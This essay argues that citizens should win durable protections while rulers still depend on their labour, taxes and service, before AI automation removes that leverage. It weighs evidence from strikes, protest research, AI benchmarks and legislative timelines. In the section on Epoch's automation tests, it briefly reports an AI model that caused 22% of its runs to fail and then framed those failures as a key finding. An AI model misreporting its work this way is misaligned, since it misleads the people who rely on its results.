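# Securing lasting protections while rulers still depend on people

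## The argument for acting while rulers still need people

Governments depend on the people they govern to grow food, run power stations, pay taxes, staff ministries and serve in the army, and a ruler who loses too much of that help rarely lasts. This dependence gives ordinary people leverage, meaning the harm they can credibly threaten to do to a ruler by withdrawing work, taxes, service or obedience, or by revolting. Since early 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that machines may take over enough of the work to eliminate this leverage. Some of them conclude that citizens should secure lasting protections while they can still bargain for them.

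### Why rulers have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states look after their citizens largely because they need them. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they attribute public schooling and wider political rights partly to the state's need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. Tax collection relies mostly on voluntary compliance, since no state can supervise every taxpayer. Officials have some discretion in how they apply the law. Soldiers and police can restrain a government by refusing particular orders. If it does too much harm to the population they come from, they can also overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

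Even dictators need people, at least to guard their prisons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocrats rely on human beings to carry out their orders, and that most people have some limit to how inhumane they are willing to be.

However, being needed does not by itself give people leverage. Borretti points out in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that medieval peasants grew all the food but could not act together because they were poor, illiterate and scattered. Industrial workers, by contrast, could read and lived close together in cities. Borretti expects the opposite of the peasants' problem after advanced AI, when people will be in constant contact with each other but have nothing left to withhold.

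### How AI could remove the need by stages

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how AI could replace a company's workers from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. A firm finds that AI does junior work cheaply and stops hiring juniors. Those already there are promoted, and nobody takes their place. Layoffs come later, often when a recession or a bad quarter gives managers a reason, and spread up through middle and senior management until a few executives direct a workforce of machines. In some firms the board may then replace the executives as well, though Drago and Laine call this stage speculative. They also allow that regulation, unions or sceptical investors could slow the process. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* predicts that AI will affect offices first and blue-collar workplaces soon after, as robotics advances.

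As AI systems replace workers and produce more of the output, governments would draw more of their income from the companies that own those systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to care less about their citizens' skills and productivity as a result. Governments also have reasons to automate their own work. AI administrators work around the clock, and if the government controls them, they do not build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Governments that hold back also risk falling behind foreign competitors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who puts down uprisings with an army and police force of drones and robots that are always loyal.

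Partial automation is the stage between today's economy and a fully automated one, when machines do much of the work a state and economy need, but not all of it. The argument for early action concerns a window within or before that stage, when citizens have enough leverage to win a protection and enough time to put it into force. This window may close gradually. If a government automates its offices but keeps human police, it still has to worry about what the police will refuse to do. Strikes can still hurt a government that has robot police and human workers, but it can clear the picket line without needing human officers to cooperate.

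### The argument in four premises

Put formally, the case for acting early runs as follows.

1. **Citizens have leverage now.** The relevant evidence is the share of output and public revenue that comes from human work, and what strikes, tax refusals and mutinies have cost governments.
2. **Automation will reduce that leverage.** This turns on how fast AI takes over tasks, and on which tasks still hold up the rest when people stop doing them.
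3. **Citizens can turn leverage into protections in time.** Opinion surveys and the speed of legislatures bear on this, as do the voting rights that governments granted around mass wars.
4. **Those protections will outlast the leverage.** Here the evidence includes formal models of broken promises, the fate of Black suffrage after the American Civil War, the ways governments have evaded constitutional limits, and the record of oil states.

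The conclusion that citizens should win protections while they still have leverage depends on all four premises. A reader who doubts that automation will reduce that leverage has no reason to hurry, and one who doubts that protections will last has a reason to prefer another approach, such as delaying automation.

Few people dispute that citizens have leverage today. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers in the United States have received around 60% of national output for more than a century. But *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* observes that the people affected tend to be the ones who extract social contracts from the powerful, and it predicts a real backlash against AI only if and when job losses pick up. If that is right, people will be most motivated to demand protections after they have lost the jobs that gave them leverage. Mass unemployment might also wreck the institutions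 through which citizens could have won those protections. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* notes that German unemployment stood at just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain after the eurozone crisis.

The claim that protections last is the most open to challenge of the four because it faces a commitment problem. People do not believe a promise when the side making it will later be able and willing to break it. Drago and Laine raise this doubt about autocrats who build welfare states under threat of revolt, since they can return to repression once the threat has passed. The opposing view is that rights, once granted, gain the support of courts, habits and defenders, and no longer need the force that first won them. Most of the argument's implications depend on which view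 is closer to the truth.

### Formal and actual power

Formal power is power given by law, such as a vote or a veto. Actual power comes from wealth, arms, numbers or organisation, regardless of the law. Suppose a waitress's contract lets her refuse late shifts. She refuses them while the restaurant's owner is struggling to find staff. Then the town fills with people looking for work. Her contract has not changed, but she now takes the late shifts because she knows the owner could quickly replace her. The cook has no such clause, but he has always chosen his own hours because nobody else can run the kitchen.

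Scholars disagree about how far the vote resembles her contract. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, predicts that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and suggests that redistribution could focus on people who lose their jobs to automation. On this view, formal political power is enough to secure a share of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections may continue but doubt that they would decide much. Politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation could ignore their wishes with little consequence.

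*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) regards the gap between formal and actual power as an old one. It cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that despite universal suffrage "American voters were powerless against owners". Polanyi overstated the point, since Congress had passed both the Social Security Act and a law protecting trade unions in 1935. But many of the voters who gained from those laws were also workers who could strike, so we cannot tell from this episode what votes achieve on their own. The same problem affects nearly all the evidence from democracies, because voters have usually held some actual power as well as formal power. Nobody has seen a modern democracy run for long after it stopped needing its voters as workers and soldiers.

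### How versions of the argument differ

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it from them. Firms, ministries and individuals each hand work to AI because it is better or cheaper and because their rivals are doing the same. Companies that grow rich this way then use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes resistance harder. Eventually, politicians may lose control too. This complicates the idea of citizens bargaining with a ruler, since a ruler's promise is worth little if the ruler will not be in charge when it falls due.

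The paper also sees a problem with the most obvious remedy, which is for the state to tax AI and support people who have lost their jobs. This would relieve their poverty but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Legal limits on AI may help for a while, but the more profit a limit costs firms, the harder they will work to get round it. The paper says that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but it maintains that intervention is currently possible.

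Drago and Laine focus on the incentives of powerful people. They argue that states and companies which create and use artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human work) lose their incentive to invest in people, much as the rulers of some oil states neglect theirs. They call this the "intelligence curse". They concede that incentives influence societies without determining what happens. Yet they think institutional reforms alone would not be stable, so they want to change the incentive itself by favouring technology that makes workers more productive over technology that replaces them. That would lengthen the period in which states and firms need people, and give political movements time to form. They warn that the reaction would be much more chaotic if a society both recognised and went through full automation within one election cycle. Their plan is best read as a hedge against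 the risk that protections will fail once people lose their leverage, since it aims to delay that loss.

Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy needs the whole population, and that if this economic leverage goes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". A small group could then steer policy with its money, without using force. He compares John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune reached about 2% of American output in the Gilded Age, with Elon Musk, whose fortune of roughly $700 billion already exceeds that share of today's economy. Amodei proposes progressive taxation and a revival of philanthropy, and describes his economic remedies as ways to gain time. He acknowledges his own interest in the subject and includes AI companies in his list of actors who might misuse AI to seize power.

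A later Amodei essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), describes a different "window of opportunity". Amodei argues that policymakers are unusually open to action because the evidence of AI's risks has become clear and the public has turned against leaving the technology unregulated. That window depends on political attention, whereas the one in the four-premise argument depends on rulers needing people. Attention could fade while governments still need their workers, or it could last until well after they stop needing them, when citizens would have sympathetic policymakers but little bargaining power.

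*Position* (2026) states the deadline most explicitly. It proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, and argues that governments must pass it before they lose all incentive to look after their people. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* lists weaker bargaining power for workers, extreme inequality and lost tax revenue as harms that institutional choices could still prevent, and calls for reforms to taxation, redistribution and corporate governance.

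### What citizens might try to secure

The proposed protections belong to three families, and outside support could back any of them.

Amodei would support civil-liberties legislation, or "maybe even a constitutional amendment", against abuses such as AI-driven mass surveillance. Drago and Laine mention constitutional requirements that governments meet people's basic needs. Such rules grant formal power. Putting them in a constitution makes them harder to repeal than ordinary laws, provided that somebody with actual power still insists on following the procedure.

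**Broad ownership of AI.** If wages disappear, people could live on a share of the income from AI. Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and is required to pay a set percentage directly to citizens. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals released with Amodei's essay of the same name, ties its measures to the severity of unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, it would open existing capital accounts to more people and widen what the accounts may hold, which is now limited to index funds and excludes direct stakes in AI companies. It reserves sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing for unprecedented unemployment. This order makes sense as economic relief, but it looks backwards as a way of using leverage, because by then the people who need the shares would have lost much of their power to demand them.

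**Distributed control of compute.** Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have a powerful processor and that, in the meantime, smaller groups will control their own clusters. Of the three families, this comes closest to giving people actual power, because those who hold the machines can use them without permission, at least until someone seizes the hardware or cuts the electricity. The main obstacle is cost, since powerful chips are expensive and providers make AI cheap by pooling requests from many users in large facilities.

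**An outside guarantee.** An external guarantor is a foreign state or international body that commits to upholding a domestic settlement. Its power does not depend on the citizens' own leverage. The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes is close to this. Members would share chips and defend one another, and would have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it at home. But each would retain full authority over its own affairs, so the main penalty for a government that turned on its citizens would be losing the coalition's benefits. That could hurt a small country that imports all its chips, but it would be a much weaker threat to the United States, because the other members would rely on its technology.

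## What leverage is and how automation reduces it

A threat to revolt or withdraw help gives citizens leverage only if carrying it out would deprive the ruler of something essential, such as revenue, electricity or loyal police. The ruler must also believe that enough people would carry out the threat. A union that wins concessions by threatening a general strike has used its leverage even if nobody stops work.

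### A simple measure

A rough measure of leverage multiplies three quantities:

leverage = a × c × (1 − r)

Here a is the chance that enough people withdraw together, c is the share of what the ruler needs that stops if they do, and r is the share of that loss that machines can replace during the dispute. The result is the share of the ruler's needs that the threat puts at risk, on average.

Suppose a general strike in some country has a 30% chance of happening and would stop 60% of what the government needs. If machines could make up a tenth of the loss, leverage is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162. A few years later, AI systems could cover 70% of the loss. Leverage has fallen by two thirds, to 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.054, even though firms and ministries have kept all their staff. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real country.

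The words "during the dispute" matter. A port that would need two years to install automatic cranes cannot use them to break a three-week strike, so r is close to zero. If the cranes are already installed and the port keeps its drivers because of a union agreement, r is high. Because people can lose leverage while keeping their jobs, unemployment figures would give poor warning of the loss.

The three quantities also affect each other. Workers who expect machines to cover for them have less reason to risk their pay, so a would probably fall as r rose. If a halved to 0.15 in the example, leverage would drop to 0.027, a sixth of its original value. Layoffs would reduce c, because unemployed people can take strikers' places. British strikes have tended to end better for unions when national unemployment was lower.

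The formula leaves out what the ruler would lose by giving in. A dictator who expects to go to prison after conceding may put up with enormous losses first.

### Why jobs, pay and popularity are poor guides

Borretti argues that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike. The same goes for personal chefs and boutique fitness instructors. If automation moved most people into work of this kind, workers could have very little leverage even in a country with full employment.

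One objection is that rich countries have been moving into services for decades without becoming more authoritarian. Borretti replies that services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikes in the rest can still paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dockers. Borretti dislikes this reply because it predicts no visible change until machines also do the material work, which makes it hard to falsify.

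Workers' leverage depends on how much stops when they strike and how quickly somebody else can restart it, so the distinction between services and material work is also too crude. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020) recounts how hospital workers in Hong Kong struck in February 2020 to make the government close the border with mainland China. The government shut all but three of its border checkpoints.

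Wages can rise while leverage falls. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last ones. *Social Democracy and the Decline of Strikes* makes the related point that in theories of labour politics, "power" means the ability to shape society, which includes more than workers' strength in the labour market.

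Labour's share of national income is a better guide, but it measures what people are paid rather than what would stop without them, which is what c measures. The engineers who balance a national power grid earn a tiny fraction of national income but could halt most economic activity.

Popularity differs from leverage because public approval alone does not halt services such as trains. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 poll in which 71% of Americans approved of labour unions, yet few private-sector workers belong to one. Public sympathy can increase leverage if bystanders join in.

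### What AI does to each channel

A strike by Britain's coal miners brought on the February 1974 general election, because most of the country's electricity came from coal. Where AI lets an employer run the work without the strikers, it raises r and weakens the strike. Technology can also lower a. Reiber and colleagues reviewed 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and found 33 instances of employers using digital technology for surveillance and 19 of using it for scabbing, meaning to keep work going despite a strike. They chose cases where reporters had already pointed to technology, and did not search for the employers' side, so the counts show how employers use technology in these ways but not how often.

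Tax refusal works best when people pay the tax themselves. In 1990, huge numbers of Britons refused to pay the poll tax, a flat charge that councils billed to each adult, and the government replaced it within three years. An employee whose firm deducts income tax from each payslip has much less to withhold. AI would weaken tax refusal further by moving the tax base from wages to company profits, though corporate taxes made up only about 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a model of public finances in the European Union, finds that automation raises tax receipts by less than it raises output, and that it may not ease the pressure on budgets, since the cost of public services can grow along with wages. European governments may therefore still need their citizens' taxes for some time after AI has made their economies richer.

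Once an AI system handles the casework, officials lose most of their chances to refuse or delay an order, and a government can more easily pick loyal people for the few supervising jobs that remain. Kulveit and colleagues add that laws drafted and interpreted by AI may become too complex for people to follow unaided. Officials who cannot tell whether an order is lawful will find it harder to refuse it.

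Refusal by soldiers and police has probably decided more uprisings than any other kind of refusal. In Romania in 1989, after a week of protests, the defence minister ordered the troops to withdraw, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime collapsed. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, in *The Pillars of Protest*, cite an estimate that nonviolent campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed if they cause large-scale defections in the security forces. That figure surely overstates the effect, because soldiers also desert regimes that are already falling. But the report gives plausible reasons for defection that don't apply to armed drones: soldiers find it hard to attack unarmed people, and some have friends or relatives in the crowd.

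A consumer boycott can put pressure on a ruler through businesses. White business owners in South Africa who were losing money to boycotts pressed for the negotiations that ended apartheid. But people can only withhold purchases if they have money to spend, and those who lose their jobs to automation may not. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how firms could destroy their own customer base this way. Each firm gains by automating, but all firms share the loss when its former workers spend less. So they all automate, even if they all foresee the fall in demand.

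People can revolt only if they can organise before the police reach them. Soviet citizens were literate and did all the work of an industrial economy, which would give them a high *c*. Borretti suggests that surveillance and censorship kept them from coordinating, so *a* stayed close to zero. With cheap AI, a government could in effect assign a skilled intelligence analyst to every citizen. Such surveillance threatens the other channels too, since strikes and mutinies require people to trust each other with a plan.

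### Three hard cases

Automation can give some people more leverage before it takes it away. Suppose a government runs on AI, but people still have to repair the cooling systems in its data centres. When these technicians were one trade among hundreds, a might have been 0.3 and c only 0.05. With r at 0.1, their leverage was 0.0135. Now half of what the government needs depends on them, and there are few enough of them to organise easily. With a at 0.6, c at 0.5 and r unchanged, their leverage is 0.27, twenty times as much. (These figures are again invented.)

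Some evidence suggests that position matters in this way. *Worker-led dissent in the age of austerity* (Bailey, 2023) traced more than 150 prominent British disputes between 2010 and 2019. Standard national disputes led by mainstream unions mostly failed to win the workers' aims. The campaigns that could succeed included those in transport, but also local campaigns and those of small grassroots unions, so workers can also win without controlling a bottleneck.

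The technicians might settle for a pay rise, and their leverage protects other people only if they use it on those people's behalf. It also gives the government a strong reason to automate cooling repairs next. Leicht suggests in *AI & Jobs* that governments could deliberately preserve vital human roles in areas where AI is slower to improve.

Welfare recipients' spending helps keep shops in business, but Leicht argues that this gives them no leverage, because the state could stop the payments, leave the money with the taxpayers, and see roughly the same amount of spending. That seems right for the economy as a whole. A supermarket chain might still lobby to keep the payments going, since the owners of AI companies would buy fewer groceries with the same money. But then the recipients would be relying on the chain's leverage, because refusing to shop would mostly hurt themselves. They could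 still vote or revolt.

A ruler who orders a conscript army to fire on a crowd needs the cooperation of thousands of young people from the same towns as the crowd. If drones replace the conscripts, those young people no longer have an order to refuse. Some leverage passes to the commanders, programmers and mechanics who keep the drones flying, but the ruler needs far fewer of them and can therefore select them carefully and pay them well.

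Leicht points out that redistribution kept growing even as armed forces became smaller and more technological. This is good evidence against any theory in which welfare closely tracks the state's need for soldiers. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because citizens who no longer served in the army could still strike, and governments still taxed their wages.

### What withdrawal has achieved

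The best-known figures come from Chenoweth, who counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that aimed to remove a country's leaders or win territorial independence. Of these, 325 were mainly nonviolent. Among the campaigns that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded outright, meaning that they achieved their goal within a year of their peak. Removing leaders or winning independence is a much larger aim than securing a constitutional clause or a public stake in AI companies, and the figures are weak evidence of what citizens could win from an elected government.

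The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010. Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to changes in the movements themselves. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers also came to rely on demonstrations, which social media makes easy to call, and neglected general strikes. Even a very large march can leave c near zero if everyone then goes back to work.

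Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested the decline more formally in *Only a Moment in Time?*. They used a catalogue of 1,452 movements since 1789, which Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era*. They estimated how much a campaign for democracy raised the chance that an undemocratic country would become democratic during the campaign or within two years of its end, controlling for national income, population and the age of the regime. Campaigns clearly raised that chance only from the early 1980s to about 2014. For most of the twentieth century before then, they often helped bring down a leader but rarely brought democracy. Since about 2010, they have had no detectable effect even on whether the leader survives.

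These results cast doubt on Chenoweth's explanation. In the newer data, campaigns shrank during the years when they worked best and grew again after 2010. Changes in the diversity of movements and in the level of repression don't fit the pattern either. On evidence they call suggestive, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues think it more likely that campaigns succeeded when a ruler's own allies and foreign backers were ready to accept reform. In the Philippines, for example, the United States pressed Ferdinand Marcos to call elections, then withdrew its support. If they are right, the same leverage achieves much more in some decades than in others, and citizens today would be bargaining in an unfavorable one. AI can hardly be the main cause of the decline in success, which began well before machines could replace many strikers or soldiers.

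Whether protest leads to democracy also depends on who takes part. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, recorded which social group dominated each major protest movement between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers than any other kind of movement or no mass protest at all. The evidence for the urban middle classes was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. Their summary gives no effect sizes. Part of the difference may come from tactics, since 69% of worker-dominated movements were nonviolent, compared with 25% of peasant-led ones, according to *The Pillars of Protest*. Workers may also be more likely to organise in countries that are already close to democracy. An earlier version of the research, *Who Revolt?*, tested for that kind of problem and still found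 a robust link.

Organisation seems to explain some of the workers' success. *Striking it Free?* (2017) finds that campaigns backed by national trade unions were more likely to succeed, less likely to fail outright and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. Larger campaigns also succeeded more often, but size was not reliably linked to later democracy. Union members already know each other and do work that the state partly depends on, so a union raises both a and c. Automating factories, ports and railways would therefore weaken the groups with the best record of winning political rights, even if most people worked elsewhere and kept their jobs.

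## How long the leverage may last

Citizens need to keep their leverage until a promised reform is in force, because a government can drop it halfway through once the pressure behind it disappears. The window for winning a concession is therefore the time until leverage falls below the level needed to win it, minus the time needed to enact it and put it into force.

### Calculating the window

Set today's leverage at 1 and suppose it halves every h years. If a concession requires leverage of at least m and takes E years to enact, then

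window = h × log₂(1/m) − E

Suppose a concession requires leverage of 0.4 and takes three years to enact. If leverage halves every three years, it falls to 0.4 after about four years, so citizens have about one year to start. If it halves every ten years, it falls to 0.4 after about 13 years, so they have about ten. The half-life is just over three times as long, but the window is about ten times as long, because the three years of enactment take up three quarters of the shorter period and less than a quarter of the longer one.

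Leverage, measured as a × c × (1 − r), falls to 0.4 of its starting level if r, the share of a strike's damage that machines can offset, rises from 10% to 64% and nothing else changes. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the fall may not be smooth. A government might depend completely on its police until the year robots can replace them, and then hardly at all. The leverage needed also depends on the protection sought, since better unemployment benefits cost a government less than a permanent share of AI profits.

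How quickly people's leverage fades depends on what AI can do, what firms and governments have deployed, and what rulers believe they can do without. These can change years apart. Suppose AI becomes able to run a tax office in 2027, but the ministry doesn't install it until 2031. If the finance minister decides in 2029 that the staff are no longer needed, their threat to strike stops working that year. If they strike before 2031, the minister will discover that the replacement is not ready.

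### What AI can do

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a test from 240 real freelance projects representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* explains that an AI system has to complete a project from start to finish, to the standard a client would expect from a professional. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain may come from the stronger tools the testers gave newer models for working as agents, rather than from the models themselves.

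The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, a model set a length limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then treated the failures as a key finding. On the other hand, Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because AI now usually gets it right first time, and staff have partly handed that job over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models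 tested met the employee standard either.

Tests like these leave out most of the work that gives people leverage. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that existing AI benchmarks have five or more questions on at least one task in only 208 of 923 American occupations. That includes 29 of 36 computing occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. A model could finish every project in the Remote Labor Index without being able to replace a dockworker or a police officer.

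The speed of AI's improvement may matter more than its present level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

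That estimate is loose. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for the future.

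If leverage had been on course to halve every ten years and the whole process now ran twice as fast, citizens would have about three and a half years to start, instead of ten. The whole process would run that fast only if deployment sped up as much as research has.

### What firms and governments have deployed

Spending on AI is accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows any faster than before.

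The effect on employment is much smaller so far. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that, since the release of ChatGPT, employment had fallen among early-career Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which extends their work with payroll data, notes that older workers and less exposed occupations show no such disruption, so total employment has changed little. This pattern fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms would start by not hiring juniors.

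Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 American job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. For comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The AI count may be too low, because it covers only firms that name AI as the cause, or too high, because some firms use AI as an excuse. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

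Labour's share of US income has reached a record low. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it does not contradict Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60%. It is also weak evidence about AI, because the share had been drifting down for decades before chatbots came into wide use.

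Armies have automated their weapons much faster than they have reduced their need for soldiers. In 2024, Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, but also lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 because it was short of troops. Police use drones mainly for surveillance. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots for deadly force in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that a fully automated drone army "sounds like science fiction today". Soldiers and police, whose refusal has probably decided more uprisings than any other group's, are therefore still hard to replace, though surveillance drones can already make a crowd easier to break up.

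### What rulers believe they can do without

Rulers rarely say whom they could do without, so the evidence on how long people's leverage may last is indirect. Employers offer a rough comparison. The Swedish payments company Klarna boasted in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, then began recruiting people again in 2025 because quality had suffered. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht worries that firms will skip rounds of junior hiring merely because they suspect AI agents might do the work.

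A government that expects reliable police robots in three years could stall by appointing a commission when citizens demand constitutional change. Citizens could then lose their leverage before any robots arrived. They would gain time if rulers overestimated how much they still depended on people. Politicians who built their careers in fear of a rail strike, for example, may go on making concessions to rail unions after the trains can run without drivers.

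### Short and long forecasts

In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

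These forecasts concern different events. Junior analysts can lose their jobs without citizens losing much leverage, whereas full automation would leave citizens almost none. Leverage would probably drop below a level like 0.4 between these two points, so anyone who accepts Erdil's median should expect that to happen before 2040. Even Erdil, whose forecast is slower, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is sooner than a three-year enactment that began today could finish.

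The World Economic Forum projects 89 million net new jobs worldwide by 2032, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. That projection could easily be right, but new jobs add to people's leverage only if a ruler would quickly miss the work.

The first reason the leverage may last is that large organisations adopt technology slowly. They take years to change their software, retrain staff and rewrite their procedures, however capable the technology is. Amodei accepts this, and says it is why the forecast for entry-level jobs extends to five years even though AI capable of most work may come much sooner. But Amodei expects startups either to help older companies adopt AI or to put them out of business.

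Slow adoption of AI protects workers' jobs more than their leverage, because a ministry that has put off buying AI software for a decade might install it within two weeks if its clerks went on strike. It protects leverage most where replacing workers requires building physical equipment, such as a fleet of robot ambulances.

For that reason, the argument from physical work seems to me stronger for leverage than for wages.

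Many of the people who could bring a country to a halt by refusing to work do physical jobs, and each robot that might replace them has to be manufactured. But Amodei argues that machines already do much physical labour, that driving will soon be automated too, and that powerful AI would speed up the design of robots and then control them. On this view, the need for physical work prolongs people's leverage, but probably not by much.

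The bottleneck argument holds that people become more valuable as machines take over the other parts of their work. If machines do 90% of a job, a worker can spend the whole day on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. Amodei replies that AI companies look for these gaps after each release and train the next model to fill them, often within months. His reply is persuasive for office tasks, where a company can collect thousands of examples, but less so for jobs like repairing a substation in a storm.

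### How long protections take to enact

The table applies the worked example to some real enactment times, keeping the required leverage at 0.4. A negative window means citizens would have had to start that long ago.

| Protection | Period | Years taken | Window if leverage halves every 3 years | Window if it halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German amendment on borrowing | March 2025 | 0.06 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
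| US voting age of 18 (26th Amendment) | March to July 1971 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, first call to entry into force | 1996 to 1999 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, signing to entry into force | 1993 to 1997 | 4.3 | −0.3 | 8.9 |
| Alaska Permanent Fund, referendum to first dividend | 1976 to 1982 | 5.6 | −1.6 | 7.6 |
| Norway's oil fund, law to first deposit | 1990 to 1996 | 5.9 | −2.0 | 7.3 |

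The fast cases had little opposition to overcome. Only 19 members of the House of Representatives voted against the 26th Amendment, partly because a Supreme Court ruling had left states facing the expense of separate voter rolls for federal and state elections. In Germany, the parties behind the change could assemble a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A protection that limits the government's own power is unlikely to pass so easily. The amendment that gave American women the vote took 42 years to get from its first introduction in Congress, in 1878, to ratification in 1920. The states have not ratified any amendment that Congress proposed after 1971.

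Most of the periods in the table also begin only after years of campaigning or negotiation. Diplomats worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before anyone signed it.

Ordinary legislation on AI has also been slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations taking effect later. Amodei warns that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht expects no serious American policy until 2027, after politicians have studied how AI affected the 2026 midterm elections. If a law proposed then took three years to enact, it would pass in 2030, the year by which Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field.

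### Whether slowing AI would lengthen the window

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

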